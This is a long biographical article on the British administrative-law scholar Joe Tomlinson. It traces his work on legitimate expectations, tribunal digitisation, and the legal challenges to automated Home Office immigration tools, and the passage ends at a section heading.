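# Joe Tomlinson: the career of a British scholar of administrative justice and digital government

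## Legal training, first posts and the case for studying practice

Joe Tomlinson is a British legal scholar who works on administrative law, the law that governs how public bodies use their powers. He holds a chair in administrative law at King's College London and a second post, as Distinguished Global Professor of Law, at Notre Dame Law School in the United States. His main subject is administrative justice, which covers how public bodies make decisions about individuals and how individuals can challenge those decisions. The King's College London page *Professor Joe Tomlinson* lists welfare benefits, adult social care, mental health, immigration and the use of artificial intelligence in administration among the fields he has worked in. Most of his current research is empirical and uses interviews, surveys, experiments and government data. He began with more traditional legal research, studying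 what judges had decided and whether their reasoning was coherent.

### One benefit claim

Suppose a man applies for a disability benefit and the Department for Work and Pensions turns him down. He can ask for an administrative review, in which the department reconsiders its own decision without a judge. If the department stands by its refusal, he can appeal to a tribunal, a specialist judicial body for challenges to government decisions. The tribunal hears his evidence and can replace the department's decision with its own.

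Judicial review is a different kind of challenge, in which a court examines whether the public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was the best one. A judge who finds against the department will normally send the case back for a fresh decision rather than award the benefit. Few claimants reach judicial review, because the courts expect people to use a right of appeal where they have one. It matters most where no appeal exists or where the complaint concerns a whole policy.

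Public authorities take millions of decisions a year, as Tomlinson (2020) notes in *Do we need a theory of legitimate expectations?*, and administrative review is now the largest mechanism for disputes in public law. Tribunals have long decided many more cases than the courts do on judicial review. Legal scholars, however, write mainly about judicial review, especially the principles that the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court apply, as Tomlinson did in his early publications.

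### From Manchester to York

Tomlinson completed his law degree at the University of Manchester in 2013. He had arrived expecting to try for a job in commercial law but soon became more interested in public law, he recalls in *Professor Joe Tomlinson*, a profile the university wrote for students. His tutors explained what an academic career involved and how to pursue a doctorate, and one of them became his supervisor and later his co-author. Manchester awarded him the doctorate on 19 April 2017, according to the University of York. A President's Scholarship from Manchester supported his research. In a 2017 case note, he names Robert Thomas, a Manchester professor, as the supervisor of the work behind it.

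During his doctorate, Tomlinson was a trainee at the EFTA Court in Luxembourg, in the chambers of its president, Carl Baudenbacher. The court rules on European Economic Area law for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The traineeship is listed in his biography from Blackstone Chambers, a set of London barristers where he sits on the academic panel. He also took the bar course, the training for barristers, on a Middle Temple scholarship, and was a teaching assistant at Manchester. In 2015–16 he was a visiting lecturer at King's.

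By March 2017, a month before he received his doctorate, he was a Lecturer in Public Law at the University of Sheffield. He still held that post in April 2018, when *The Digitalisation of Tribunals* (Thomas and Tomlinson, 2018) appeared. By November he was a lecturer at King's, according to his *Evidence for the Commission on Justice in Wales* (2018). Alongside these posts, from October 2017, he helped run research at the Public Law Project, a London charity. *Professor Joe Tomlinson*, a Durham University page from his later fellowship there, dates his move to the University of York as Senior Lecturer to 2019.

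### Holding government to its word

His early research was on legitimate expectation, a doctrine under which courts may hold a public body to its promise, policy or settled practice. In the best-known case, a health authority in Devon promised Pamela Coughlan, a disabled patient, that she could live in a facility called Mardon House for as long as she chose. The authority's successor later decided to move her out. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled that decision unlawful because it broke a clear promise without justification.

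Lawyers distinguish two kinds of expectation that such a promise can create. A procedural expectation concerns how the authority will decide. If it has promised to consult people first, for example, a court can make it do so. A substantive expectation concerns the benefit itself, which in Coughlan's case was a home for life. Courts accepted the procedural kind with little difficulty in the 1980s. The substantive kind is more controversial, because a judge who orders an authority to keep a promise may also be telling it how to spend its money.

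In 2016 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, ruled on a much larger broken promise. When an insurance company in Trinidad and Tobago ran into trouble in 2009, the government assured policyholders that the company would meet its obligations to them. A new government took office after the 2010 election and did not keep the promise. The judges agreed that the assurances had created a legitimate expectation, but they unanimously held that the new government could lawfully depart from it. They reached this decision because keeping the promise had severe implications for the national economy and ministers had properly considered the assurances before abandoning them.

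Tomlinson (2017), in *The Narrow Approach to Substantive Legitimate Expectations*, used this case to ask how much power the doctrine gives judges. He focused on the concurring judgment of Lord Carnwath, who had noted that the result in Coughlan was narrow but the legal discussion around it was broad. In Coughlan, the authority had made an express promise to a small group to persuade them to leave other premises. Lord Carnwath therefore favoured a narrow rule. If an authority makes a clear promise to an identifiable person or group for its own purposes, and they act in return for it or rely on it to their detriment, the authority must keep the promise unless it can show good and proportionate reasons not to. Tomlinson called this approach "both pragmatic and justified".

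Critics who feared that judges were taking over the work of government drew mostly on the text of judgments, and Tomlinson thought they should look at outcomes as well. Nobody had carried out a detailed empirical study. He found it hard to identify cases in which a substantive claim had succeeded, and harder still to find any in which the court had ordered the authority to keep its promise. He wrote that it was "highly likely" that books, articles and chapters about the dangers of the doctrine outnumbered such orders. In 2020 he repeated the comparison for England and Wales without the "highly likely". He gave no count either time, so the comparison is best read as an informed lawyer's impression.

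### Seven theories and a sink full of dishes

The 2020 article replies to the scholars Christopher Forsyth and Paul Reynolds, who both held that the doctrine lacked a clear purpose and that theorists should supply one. Reynolds (2011), in *Legitimate Expectations and the Protection of Trust in Public Officials*, had complained that the judges' own explanations were far too vague to be helpful. Tomlinson called this complaint the "conceptual critique" and drew from it four conditions for a good theory. The theory must at least broadly fit what the doctrine does, respect existing legal principle, help judges decide real cases, and rest on a single overarching value. Tomlinson reconstructed these conditions himself, since Forsyth and Reynolds do not always state what kind of theory they want.

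He then tested the available theories against these conditions. Judges have usually justified the doctrine by appealing to fairness, the prevention of abuse of power, or good administration. These principles justify most of public law, so they are too broad to explain what is special about an expectation that an official has created, and a judge who cites them still has to decide the case on some other ground. The rule of law is also too broad, and scholars disagree about what it means.

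Legal certainty, which is popular in European Union law, is the more specific idea that people should be able to know where they stand in law. But certainty for everyone can conflict with protecting one person's expectation. French courts have rejected the doctrine for this reason, and German law treats the two ideas as separate principles. Another theory is that courts protect people who have relied on a promise and lost out as a result, such as a builder who has spent money because of a planning permission. Precedent is an obstacle to this theory, because reliance can strengthen a claim but a claimant does not have to prove it, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2019. That ruling is also hard to reconcile with the narrow rule that Tomlinson had welcomed two years earlier, which included reliance or some action in return.

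Forsyth and Reynolds preferred the remaining candidate, that the doctrine protects the trust people place in officials. Tomlinson had already attacked this view in a blog post of July 2016, *The Problem with the Trust Conception of the Doctrine of Legitimate Expectations*. He argues that a person can expect something without trusting that it will happen. He imagines three housemates who always wash up straight after eating. When one of them cooks, the other two both expect her to wash up. One firmly believes that she will, but the other does not, having found her unreliable in other matters. If she leaves the dishes in the sink, both have the same grievance, yet on the trust theory only the believer has lost anything that the law should protect.

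The example also applies to Coughlan, who was nervous about the authority's promises and asked for reassurance. Tomlinson argues that it would surely make no difference to the law if she had remained unconvinced. Reynolds tried to soften the requirement by presuming trust once a claimant has received a promise, but an authority could still defeat the presumption with evidence of distrust. A wary claimant would then be worse off than a credulous one, even though the wary claimant may have judged the authority better. This is a strong objection to the theory as Forsyth and Reynolds put it, but it depends on a dictionary definition of trust as "firm belief", which a later critic challenged.

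### More than theory

If scholars want a theory at all, Tomlinson prefers the one proposed by the public lawyer Paul Daly. Daly accepts that several values lie behind the doctrine and tries to reconcile them when they conflict. This suits a principle that judges apply across the whole of government, where a promise to consult raises different concerns from a promise of a home for life. But it gives judges no rule for settling conflicts between values, and such a rule was much of what Forsyth and Reynolds were asking for. Tomlinson accepts this drawback because he doubts that anyone will find a single value behind the doctrine.

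Tomlinson's larger claim was that an empirical account of the conditions and effects of the doctrine of legitimate expectations should take priority over more theory, though he did not want theorists to stop. Scholars had written at least five books on the doctrine and had classified, compared and mapped the case law. They still could not say how claims generally ended or what decided them, which might well differ from the reasons judges gave. Nor did they know how the doctrine affected government, whether it worked differently in different policy areas, or how ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public services, dealt with broken promises. He called it an "egregious failing" that the conceptual debate had become so advanced without this knowledge.

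He saw the same bias across administrative law. In his view, scholars argued at great length about when a court may review the substance of a decision, a literature for which he admitted being "partly responsible", and neglected the routine interpretation of statutes that occupies most judicial reviews. He said in his notes that he had fully made the case only for legitimate expectations, and that proving it for the whole field would require a much broader study. He argued for empirical work in the article, but he used ordinary doctrinal methods and presented no new data on outcomes.

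David Vitale, who teaches at the University of Warwick, has since defended the trust theory. In *Reimagining the Trust Conception of Legitimate Expectations*, Vitale (2025) blames its difficulties on earlier writers who never properly defined trust, and objects to Tomlinson's use of a dictionary when philosophers and social scientists have studied the concept at length. He defines trusting an official as expecting her to keep a promise because one expects her to act with goodwill and competence. Courts, he argues, should focus on the official rather than the citizen, and ask whether she was trustworthy both in making the promise and in trying to keep it. On this view, an official who breaks a promise for good reasons, after serious efforts to honour it, has not betrayed anyone's trust.

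This is an improvement, because it explains why courts sometimes let governments break their promises. Vitale also concedes a good deal to Tomlinson. He writes that "trusting is expecting", but under his own definition a citizen can expect an official to keep a promise without trusting them, for example because the official fears the consequences of breaking it. He also accepts that it would be unfair to make claimants prove their trust, and his version drops that requirement, so the doubting housemate gets her remedy. It is less clear whether "goodwill and competence" will guide judges better than "good administration" did, because under both judges must weigh the promise against the public interest. Even a successful theory would not show how often claimants win or what public bodies do afterwards.

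The 2020 article was published after Tomlinson had taken up another subject, but it grew largely out of earlier research that the Manchester scholarship had funded. In the case note, whose manuscript dates from March 2017, he had called for the study of outcomes. That July he was already writing about the design of online tribunals, in *The Policy and Politics of Building Tribunals for a Digital Age* (2017).

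## The Public Law Project and the turn to digital government

The Public Law Project (PLP), a charity that has worked on public law since 1990, brings cases against public bodies, trains other lawyers to do the same and researches how the system works. Its recent work includes a challenge to the government's Rwanda immigration policy, according to its notice *Five new trustees*. The purposes of its research include supporting these cases and informing the people who shape public law, according to PLP's page *Research*.

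The Public Law Project (PLP), a charity, announced Tomlinson's role in *PLP appoints Joe Tomlinson as Research Director* (2017). He led a new research strategy and, according to Durham University, set up the charity's work on technology. His colleagues included Byron Karemba, a research fellow who studied whether the routes for challenging immigration decisions would cope with Brexit (*PLP Staff*). Tomlinson also wrote for practitioners, including articles for the Legal Action Group. He wrote one of these, on a bill about online court procedure, with Matthew Ahluwalia, who had joined PLP as a pupil barrister.

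When Tomlinson arrived, he was PLP's only researcher. The team had grown to ten by the time the charity announced his departure in *Fond farewell exciting opportunity* (2021). He stepped down at the end of 2021 and became a senior consultant to PLP. He has been a trustee since 6 June 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees THE PUBLIC LAW PROJECT*. PLP's register of government algorithms, which is not Tomlinson's work, listed 55 tools in 2025, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*.

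### Fewer appeals, more reviews

Before Tomlinson joined PLP, he and his former supervisor, Robert Thomas, were already studying how public spending cuts were affecting administrative justice. A £6,400 grant awarded to Thomas in 2016 supported the research. In 2017 they published an article that surveyed administrative justice under austerity and described the government's approach as "more bureaucratic rationality". The phrase adapts the American scholar Jerry Mashaw's term for administration that aims to make large numbers of decisions accurately and efficiently.

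Tomlinson and Thomas (2019) developed one part of this map in *A Different Tale of Judicial Power*, a longer article about administrative review. They argue that governments helped create the problem they later used review to solve. Tribunals were supposed to be quick and cheap. Over several decades, successive governments made them more like courts, with legally qualified judges, orderly procedures, written reasons and further appeals. Claimants generally got fairer hearings and more accurate decisions, but cases cost more and took longer. When ministers wanted savings after 2010, they sent more disputes back to the departments that had made the decisions.

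Administrative review works differently in the two largest areas, benefits and immigration. Since 2013, benefit claimants have had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions for a review, called mandatory reconsideration, before appealing to a tribunal. In immigration, a 2014 Act removed most rights of appeal outside asylum and human rights cases, and administrative review replaced them. An applicant who loses at that stage can reach a judge only through judicial review.

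Tomlinson and Thomas compared the two routes using official figures, mostly from around 2015–16:

| | Benefits: review | Benefits: appeal | Immigration: review | Immigration: appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per case | £80 | £592 | about £80 (estimate) | £707 |
| Average time | 13 days | 125 days | 15 days | 230 days |
| Successful challenges | 15% | 61% | 18% | 49% |

The gap in the benefits figures suggests that reviewers were missing many of the department's mistakes, because tribunals should otherwise have found few left to correct. The comparison is not exact, because people who persist to an appeal may have stronger cases and tribunals often hear evidence that reviewers never saw. The immigration figure is also uncertain. In a book published the same year, Tomlinson put the success rate for reviews carried out in the UK at 8 per cent in 2015–16 and 3.4 per cent a year later. All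 of these figures are far below the rate for appeals.

Benefit appeals fell by 73 per cent in the year after mandatory reconsideration began. The department took this as proof that it was resolving disputes earlier. Robert Martin, a former president of the tribunal chamber that hears benefit appeals, feared that people with winnable cases were giving up after a second refusal. Tomlinson and Thomas shared this concern. They acknowledged, however, that the department had also been making initial decisions more slowly after a contractor left, so the fall alone cannot show how many people with good cases gave up.

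They argued that administrative review, as it then operated, made it harder for people to get wrong decisions corrected, though they did not object to it in principle. A student whose visa is refused, for example, may get an answer from a review in 15 days, whereas an appeal could end long after term has started. They also used this criticism to question a familiar argument that judges were gaining too much power over government, because judges were losing influence in these areas, which affect far more people than judicial review does.

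The research reached the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms. Thomas proposed a project on administrative review, and the Commission chose it as one of 13 topics from 1,315 submissions. This account comes from *Shaping Administrative Justice Policy-Making*, a case study the University of Manchester submitted to a national assessment of research, so it presents the results in a good light. The Commission had not reported when Manchester wrote the case study.

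Thomas had studied immigration judicial reviews on his own before he and Tomlinson carried out an empirical study of them. A claimant needs a judge's permission to proceed, and a judge usually considers the request on paper first. Thomas found that claimants did better when they could renew the request at a hearing, where about 20 per cent succeeded. There were roughly 2,500 such hearings a year. According to the University of Manchester, the senior judge in charge of tribunals used this finding to argue against a Cabinet Office proposal to restrict the hearings, and the government withdrew it. Claimants who persist to a hearing may have better cases, so the hearing may not explain the whole difference. But the result gave lawyers a reason to be careful about any reform that changed how judges heard people.

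### From Toronto to a book

The largest such reform, the government's plan to move courts and tribunals online, was already under way. In the acknowledgements of *Justice in the Digital State* (2019), Tomlinson recalls being in rooms with lawyers, officials and charity workers who were beginning to face the effects of technology on their work. He says that watching his PLP colleagues grapple with the plan was a large part of his motivation for writing the book, and that working with them forced him to rethink assumptions he might have kept inside a university.

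Tomlinson was interested in digital government before he joined PLP, as his July 2017 primer on online tribunals shows. Earlier that year, he held a visiting position at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, where he developed much of his research on how officials design public services. His chapter on tribunals also built on research with Thomas and Karemba. At PLP, he worked among lawyers whose clients would have to live with the move to digital government.

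The book is short, and it offers a way of examining new technology in administrative justice rather than a theory of it. Tomlinson asks readers to consider four issues:

- **Evidence** is what a change does in practice, such as whether online appeals lead to more or fewer people receiving benefits.
- **Politics** is any view about the outcomes government should pursue, which affects whether a reform counts as a success.
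- **Models** are the simplified accounts that scholars use to explain a system, and that they may have to abandon when the system changes.
- **Design** covers practical choices, from the rules on costs to the wording of an appeal form.

Tomlinson complained that public lawyers lacked basic facts, and a year later he made the same case about legitimate expectations. He warned lawyers not to leave design decisions to technologists, who have no special authority on how public institutions should work. He compared technology to a new building material, which gives government another way to do its job but does not determine what the job is. These four issues are useful mainly because they make it harder to judge a reform on its technology alone, though they are not enough to establish whether it is good.

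### Paying for judicial review online

Citizens rather than officials brought crowdfunding into judicial review. Tomlinson cites the barrister Tom Hickman's 2017 estimate that a very simple judicial review with a two-hour hearing would cost £8,000 to £10,000, and a substantial two-day case £80,000 to £200,000. A claimant who loses may also have to pay some of the government's costs. As legal aid shrank, campaigners began to ask the public for money.

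On CrowdJustice, one of the main platforms, a claimant with a lawyer sets a target and a deadline. If donations reach the target, the platform keeps 6 per cent plus VAT and sends the rest to the claimant's solicitor. If they fall short, donors pay nothing.

Public interest cases had mostly come from a few organisations, such as Liberty and Greenpeace, whose boards and members gave them reasons to litigate carefully. Tomlinson called this a closed model and thought crowdfunding might open it to new people and causes. Brexit challenges attracted many donors, but a prisoner with a good claim might attract hardly any. He also worried that a run of badly managed cases would give ministers an excuse to restrict judicial review. He proposed that professional regulators set ethical standards for the lawyers, who have the most control over how a case proceeds. The shift to an open model was a prediction,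 and he gave no count of crowdfunded cases to support it.

### The tribunals gamble

In September 2016 the Lord Chancellor and two senior judges announced that tribunals would become "digital by default". HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs them, would start with social security appeals and then move to immigration. Social security was a demanding place to begin because it was the largest tribunal jurisdiction, with about 150,000 appeals a year, and many of the people appealing were ill or disabled.

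Under the existing system, people who appealed sent in papers, waited months and usually had no contact with the judge before the hearing. In 2017 a social security appeal took 20 weeks on average and an immigration appeal took 51. The new plan was for people to appeal online and follow their case by text message and email. The department and the tribunal would share documents automatically. A judge could join an exchange of messages early on, identify the points in dispute and decide easy cases without a traditional hearing. The hope was that most appeals would take one or two weeks rather than 20.

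The government also planned to cut about 5,000 court staff and close hearing centres. Tomlinson called this combination a gamble because it relied on technology to provide more access to justice for much less money. If the online service worked, people would get faster decisions without travelling, but if it failed, those who needed a traditional hearing would have fewer staff to help them and perhaps have to travel further.

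He took the possible benefits seriously. Waiting for a hearing is stressful, and paper files go missing. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal, which tried online appeals early, found that messages quickly narrowed the parties' disagreements. But deciding an appeal against a parking fine is much simpler than deciding whether a person is too ill to work. Judges often have to decide whether someone is telling the truth, and many believe they do this best in person. Success rates already differed between oral and paper appeals, so moving appeals online might change who won.

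Some people also had no internet access, or did not want to settle something so important on a website. The government promised help by telephone and web chat and said it would keep paper forms for those who needed them. Tomlinson thought people might also drop out while seeking this help, especially if they had to visit a support centre several times.

The savings were uncertain too. An easier process might attract more appeals than the tribunals could handle. Or too few people might use it, leaving HMCTS to pay for both an online system and a traditional one. Sir Ernest Ryder, then the senior judge in charge of tribunals, had described such duplication in an existing online service for money claims. More than 180,000 people a year used it, but a civil servant printed each form they submitted and made up a paper file.

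Tomlinson thought most opinions about how online appeals would turn out, hopeful or cynical, were largely speculation, and he made no prediction himself. Online appeals might revive tribunals after the growth of administrative review, or weaken them further. He therefore asked the government to publish data on the new system and support detailed research into how it worked.

### Testing with users

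Parliament had little say in the details because the programme mostly changed how people would use the law, not the law itself. Civil servants designed the new services using "agile", a method from the technology industry in which a team builds part of a service, tries it on users and revises it. HMCTS first researched what people needed, then tested a prototype, opened a larger version to the public and kept improving the live service. Under the older "waterfall" method, officials had designed systems mainly around their own view of what was needed. Government had good reason to try a different method after a long series of expensive IT failures.

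The difficulty was that there appeared to be little testing. Between June 2017 and October 2018, the team working on social security appeals ran seven rounds of initial research and eight rounds of prototype testing. The tests involved 68 people, including 29 who had appealed and 26 judges, but only one claimants' representative. Thirteen of the laboratory sessions took place in London, with one each in Manchester, Birmingham and Newcastle. HMCTS also ran surveys, but little information about them was public. Tests of this size are too small to show whether disabled people win less often online, though they can reveal a confusing form.

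Tomlinson welcomed the attention to users and thought that building in stages reduced the risk of one large collapse. But he was concerned that officials asked users how a service should work online after others had already decided to put it online. The tests were also private, and outsiders complained that the government had not consulted them, while officials felt they had been consulting constantly. Users may also value speed and convenience over procedural safeguards that they do not yet know they will need. Tomlinson's recommendations were modest and fairly cheap, and would not have given users a say over the budget. He suggested testing each process from beginning to end, publishing the research, and either setting up expert advisory groups or writing a standard for good governance.

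### How the programme ended

By November 2022 HMCTS had partly or fully introduced 10 of its 17 planned reforms to services, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023). The budget had risen by about 10 per cent since 2016, to £1.3 billion. Expected lifetime savings had fallen by £310 million since 2019, to £2 billion.

The programme formally closed in March 2025, as the Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Evaluation Thematic Report Summary* records. In a letter to MPs that month, HMCTS said the programme had come in under budget but had not achieved everything intended, and that recent cuts to the digital work had particularly affected the County Court. HMCTS's chief executive, Nick Goodwin, said in the New Law Journal's *Court modernisation programme ends after nine years* (2025) that the work should have finished in 2022 and that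 the delay had increased the cost. Both statements can be true if "under budget" refers to the later, larger budget.

HMCTS launched 14 digital services, and people had submitted more than 4.1 million cases digitally since April 2019, according to its guidance *Modernising courts and tribunals*. The consultancy Frontier Economics, in *Evaluation of HMCTS digital reform programme finds improvements for many*, reports that the reforms helped shorten cases. Members of the public were generally positive about the services. But people with limited English and some people from ethnic minorities still faced barriers, and services that were only partly digital might have created inefficiencies. Tomlinson had warned about both problems in 2019.

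It is harder to tell whether HMCTS cut the 5,000 jobs as planned. It had the equivalent of about 16,300 full-time staff in its *Annual Report 2026* (2026), almost the same as the 16,400 in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24*, but answering the question would require a comparison with 2016.

These results support Tomlinson's description of the reform as a gamble better than they support the views of its enthusiasts or cynics. Cases became faster, but later than the government had planned and without all the services it had promised. Shorter cases and satisfied users do not answer his hardest question, which was whether people with good cases would still win as often once their appeals moved online.

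## Automated decisions and how to challenge them: work with Jack Maxwell and others

From 2019 Tomlinson wrote more and more about automated decision-making, the use of software to decide cases or guide the officials who decide them. The software ranges from simple fixed rules to machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones.

His article *Justice in Automated Administration* appeared in the Oxford Journal of Legal Studies in October 2020. *Quick and Uneasy justice* (2019), which he wrote for PLP, had examined one large example, the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens living in Britain applied to stay after Brexit. The Home Office, the department responsible for immigration, had to register between 3.5 and 4 million people. It normally gave each paper form to a caseworker, often a fairly junior one, but for this scheme it relied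 first on automatic checks of government databases. Tomlinson called the result "a giant experiment in administrative justice".

He argued that the scheme gained speed by sacrificing safeguards. He took the gain seriously, because quick decisions are among the things people most want from government. But someone with complete records might have an answer within days, while someone with a broken work history would have to send more evidence and wait for a caseworker, who might trust the computer more than the applicant's papers. He expected people's experiences of the same system to grow further apart if the Home Office extended this model. He based this prediction on the scheme's design and presented no new data. He treated the scheme as a preview of the immigration system after Brexit because ministers had said it would set the tone.

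### Jack Maxwell and government secrecy

Jack Maxwell studied law in Melbourne and Oxford and has worked as a government solicitor in Victoria, Australia, according to his chambers profile, *Jack Maxwell*. He began working on automated decisions at PLP, where he was a research fellow and led a project on artificial intelligence in government. Tomlinson was PLP's research director at the time. Maxwell joined the Bar in Victoria in 2021.

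The two were writing together by January 2020. In an article for the Legal Action Group, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) complained that the public had no systematic information about the algorithms government used. Officials might fear that people would cheat the systems or that suppliers would lose commercial secrets, and some had kept poor records. As a result, a person could lose a benefit without learning that software had played a part. Few cases reached court, so the law stayed unclear for officials too.

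Maxwell and Tomlinson looked for an answer in older judgments. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled against the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence, which advises the health service on whether drugs are worth their price. The institute had modelled the cost-effectiveness of a drug made by Eisai but refused to give the company a fully working copy of the model. The judges held that the consultation was unfair because Eisai could not properly test the model's reliability without one, and they rejected arguments about confidentiality and cost. In other cases, judges required a London council to explain the formula behind its care budgets and criticised the Legal Aid Agency for withholding the calculator it used to set barristers' fees.

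In July 2020 the pair applied these rulings to school exams, which the government had cancelled because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, planned to adjust teachers' predicted grades with a statistical model that drew on each school's past results. A very able pupil at a school with a poor record might therefore get a lower grade than she deserved. In *Model students*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) argued that Ofqual had a legal duty to disclose the model in enough detail for outsiders to test it. Ofqual had promised to release the precise details only on results day, too late to influence the grades. The government abandoned the calculated grades in August, and no court ruled on the argument. In *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*, Paul Daly observed that the model was one of three algorithmic processes that British public bodies withdrew or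 substantially changed that summer.

Also in August, the Court of Appeal ruled on a facial recognition system that South Wales Police used to compare faces in public places with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, who brought the case, argued among other things that the police had not properly considered whether the system discriminated. Public bodies must by law have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had studied their false alerts and found no racial bias, because 98.5 per cent of them concerned people classed as "white north European".

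That percentage cannot show whether the system is biased without the number of people scanned from each group. Suppose the cameras scan 19,900 white people and wrongly flag 197, and scan 100 black people and wrongly flag 3. White people account for 98.5 per cent of the false alerts, but a black person is about three times as likely to trigger one. The court found the police's analysis inadequate for this reason. It also refused to let the police rely on general assurances from the manufacturer, which had declined to give details of its training data.

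The lower court had expected Bridges to identify a specific fault in the software, but the Court of Appeal held that the police should have looked for one. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) found similar reasoning in a Canadian case about risk assessments of Indigenous prisoners and a Dutch case about a secret system for detecting benefit fraud. This approach helps claimants, who rarely have the data or money to test an algorithm themselves. But Bridges had expert evidence that facial recognition systems commonly discriminate, and Maxwell and Tomlinson acknowledged that a court might require less of government when a tool is new and nobody has studied others like it.

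### A red rating for a couple

Their book, *Experiments in Automating Immigration Systems* (2022), opens with a tool for detecting sham marriages, which are entered into to get around immigration rules. Maxwell writes in the first chapter, *The Home Office Laboratory*, that the Home Office has used the tool since at least 2015.

If a British woman and an Albanian man tell their local registrar that they want to marry, the registrar sends their details to the Home Office. Software there applies eight risk factors, including the difference in their ages, their "shared travel events" and how they interacted in front of the registrar. The Home Office does not investigate couples rated green, but officials may call those rated red to an interview and demand extensive evidence about their relationship. Over 12 months in 2019 and 2020, the Home Office received 16,600 notices of marriages involving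 a non-European national and investigated 1,299 of them, or about 8 per cent.

An investigation can disrupt a genuine marriage. Officials who decide that a couple has not complied may refuse to let them marry, and the couple must then start again. They reportedly refused one couple for not producing six months of statements for a bank account that was four months old. In another case, a man spent four months in detention after a dawn raid before the Home Office accepted that his relationship was genuine. Tomlinson and Maxwell gave these examples in *Experimental automation in the UK immigration system*, a March 2022 essay for the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice in New York.

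The Home Office's own analysis found that Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian people failed more often than some other nationalities. This does not prove discrimination, since rates of sham marriage might also differ. But the department derived its criteria from historical data, which could reflect officials' earlier suspicions, and it refused to disclose most of them. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the criteria were useful predictors of sham marriage or reflected old prejudice.

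PLP spent more than two years trying to find out how the tool worked, according to a later Legal Action Group article. It learned through freedom of information requests that the tool was a random forest, a machine learning model that combines the results of many decision trees built from past cases. In early 2023 the Home Office revealed that the tool now used six criteria instead of eight, and that an official had reviewed every red rating since at least the end of 2021. That review is a safeguard, but the disclosure also meant that part of what PLP had learned was already out of date.

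### Voices in an English test

In 2014 a BBC documentary showed stand-ins taking English tests for students who needed visas. Educational Testing Service, the American company that ran the tests, then used voice recognition to search its recordings for the same voice in different candidates' tests, and trained listeners checked the matches. According to a 2019 investigation by the National Audit Office, the company classed 58 per cent of about 58,000 tests in Britain as invalid and 39 per cent as questionable, leaving 3 per cent free of suspicion.

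The Home Office treated an invalid result as evidence of fraud and cancelled or refused visas, but it generally let people with questionable results take another test. Some innocent students faced detention, deportation or years in court. At first, many students could appeal only from abroad. In 2017 the Court of Appeal ruled that this was not an adequate remedy for students who needed to give evidence in person. By March 2019 tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals, and students had won about 3,600 of them. Some won on human rights grounds, so not every win was a finding of innocence.

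Organised cheating did also take place. In 2022, after the book came out, a specialist immigration tribunal held that the Home Office's evidence was strong enough to require an answer from an accused student. The ruling weakens any claim that the voice matches were worthless, but it does not excuse the department for acting against thousands of people before they had a fair chance to contest a match. A student who had taken her own test could find it very hard to prove that the voice on a recording was hers.

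### Sorting visa applications

The Home Office introduced its Streaming Tool in 2015 to help with the millions of visa applications it receives each year. The tool used an applicant's nationality and other details to rate the application green, amber or red. Officials examined red applications more closely, so applicants of some nationalities could expect a slower and more sceptical process. Campaigners feared a feedback loop in which past refusals made a nationality look risky, leading to more scrutiny and more refusals.

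In *Category Errors*, Tomlinson (2022) tells the story of Robtel Neajai Pailey, a Liberian academic who had applied for several British visas from the United States with little trouble. When she applied from Ghana in 2018, nobody seemed to know where her passport was. She had to cancel another trip, and officials refused to refund her fees. She believed the poor service was racially motivated. Tomlinson offers the visa-rating tool as one possible explanation but says the true reason will remain a mystery. An applicant in her position cannot easily bring a legal challenge, because she may not know that software has rated her.

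Redress came through a campaign and a threatened court case rather than individual appeals. In August 2020, shortly before the case was due in court, the Home Office suspended the tool. It promised a full review covering "unconscious bias" and discrimination, according to *We’ve made some good progress on challenging unfair government algorithms* (2020) by Foxglove, one of the groups behind the challenge. The suspension helped future applicants but did nothing in itself for people who had already lost time, money or a visa. The courts never decided whether the tool was lawful.

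### Checking who had lived in Britain

The Settlement Scheme had a more generous purpose. Applicants who had lived in Britain for five years could get settled status, which allowed them to stay permanently. Those with less time could get pre-settled status, which was temporary.

An applicant scanned a passport with a phone and completed an online form. The Home Office sent the applicant's name, date of birth and National Insurance number to the tax authority, HMRC, and the Department for Work and Pensions. Their systems searched for a matching person and returned records of jobs, earnings and benefits. The Home Office then used an algorithm, whose rules it had not published, to calculate from these records how long the applicant had lived in Britain. A caseworker saw a pass for five years, a partial pass for a shorter period or a fail if there was no match. An applicant who did not pass could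 submit other evidence.

The Home Office tested the scheme in three stages, with these results:

| Test period | Applications | Decisions | Settled | Pre-settled | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| August–October 2018 | 1,053 | 924 | 64% | 36% | 0 |
| November–December 2018 | 29,987 | 27,211 | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| January–March 2019 | 200,420 | 187,959 | 69% | 31% | 0 |

In the last stage, applicants usually had a decision within four days. But the early stages mostly covered people such as hospital and university staff, whose employment records were likely to be good. The absence of refusals is also weak evidence of how often people who qualified for settled status were mistakenly given pre-settled status. Eleven people had obtained an administrative review of such a decision by mid-January 2019, and ten of them then received settled status. This group was tiny and had chosen to complain,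 so its success rate cannot be applied to everyone else. In a 2024 article, Cristina Juverdeanu described people with continuous residence and careers who were nonetheless first offered pre-settled status and had difficulty proving their entitlement to settled status.

The choice of records mattered too. HMRC did not share data on child benefit or tax credits, which women are more likely to receive. The barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters raised the same concern in a report for a legal charity, which they summarised in *Government automated-decision making*. Children had no National Insurance number to check. Tomlinson was also concerned that the Home Office would not keep the data behind each check, which would make it harder for an applicant to find out what had gone wrong.

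People who applied after Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020 could appeal to a tribunal as well as ask for a review, so the scheme offered much better redress than the visa tool. But successful applicants usually received only a digital record of their status, which they had to show to employers and landlords online. Tomlinson, Maxwell and Alice Welsh argued in *Discrimination in digital immigration status* (2022) that this blanket policy was unlawful because it disadvantaged some groups, including disabled and older people.

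### The case for caution

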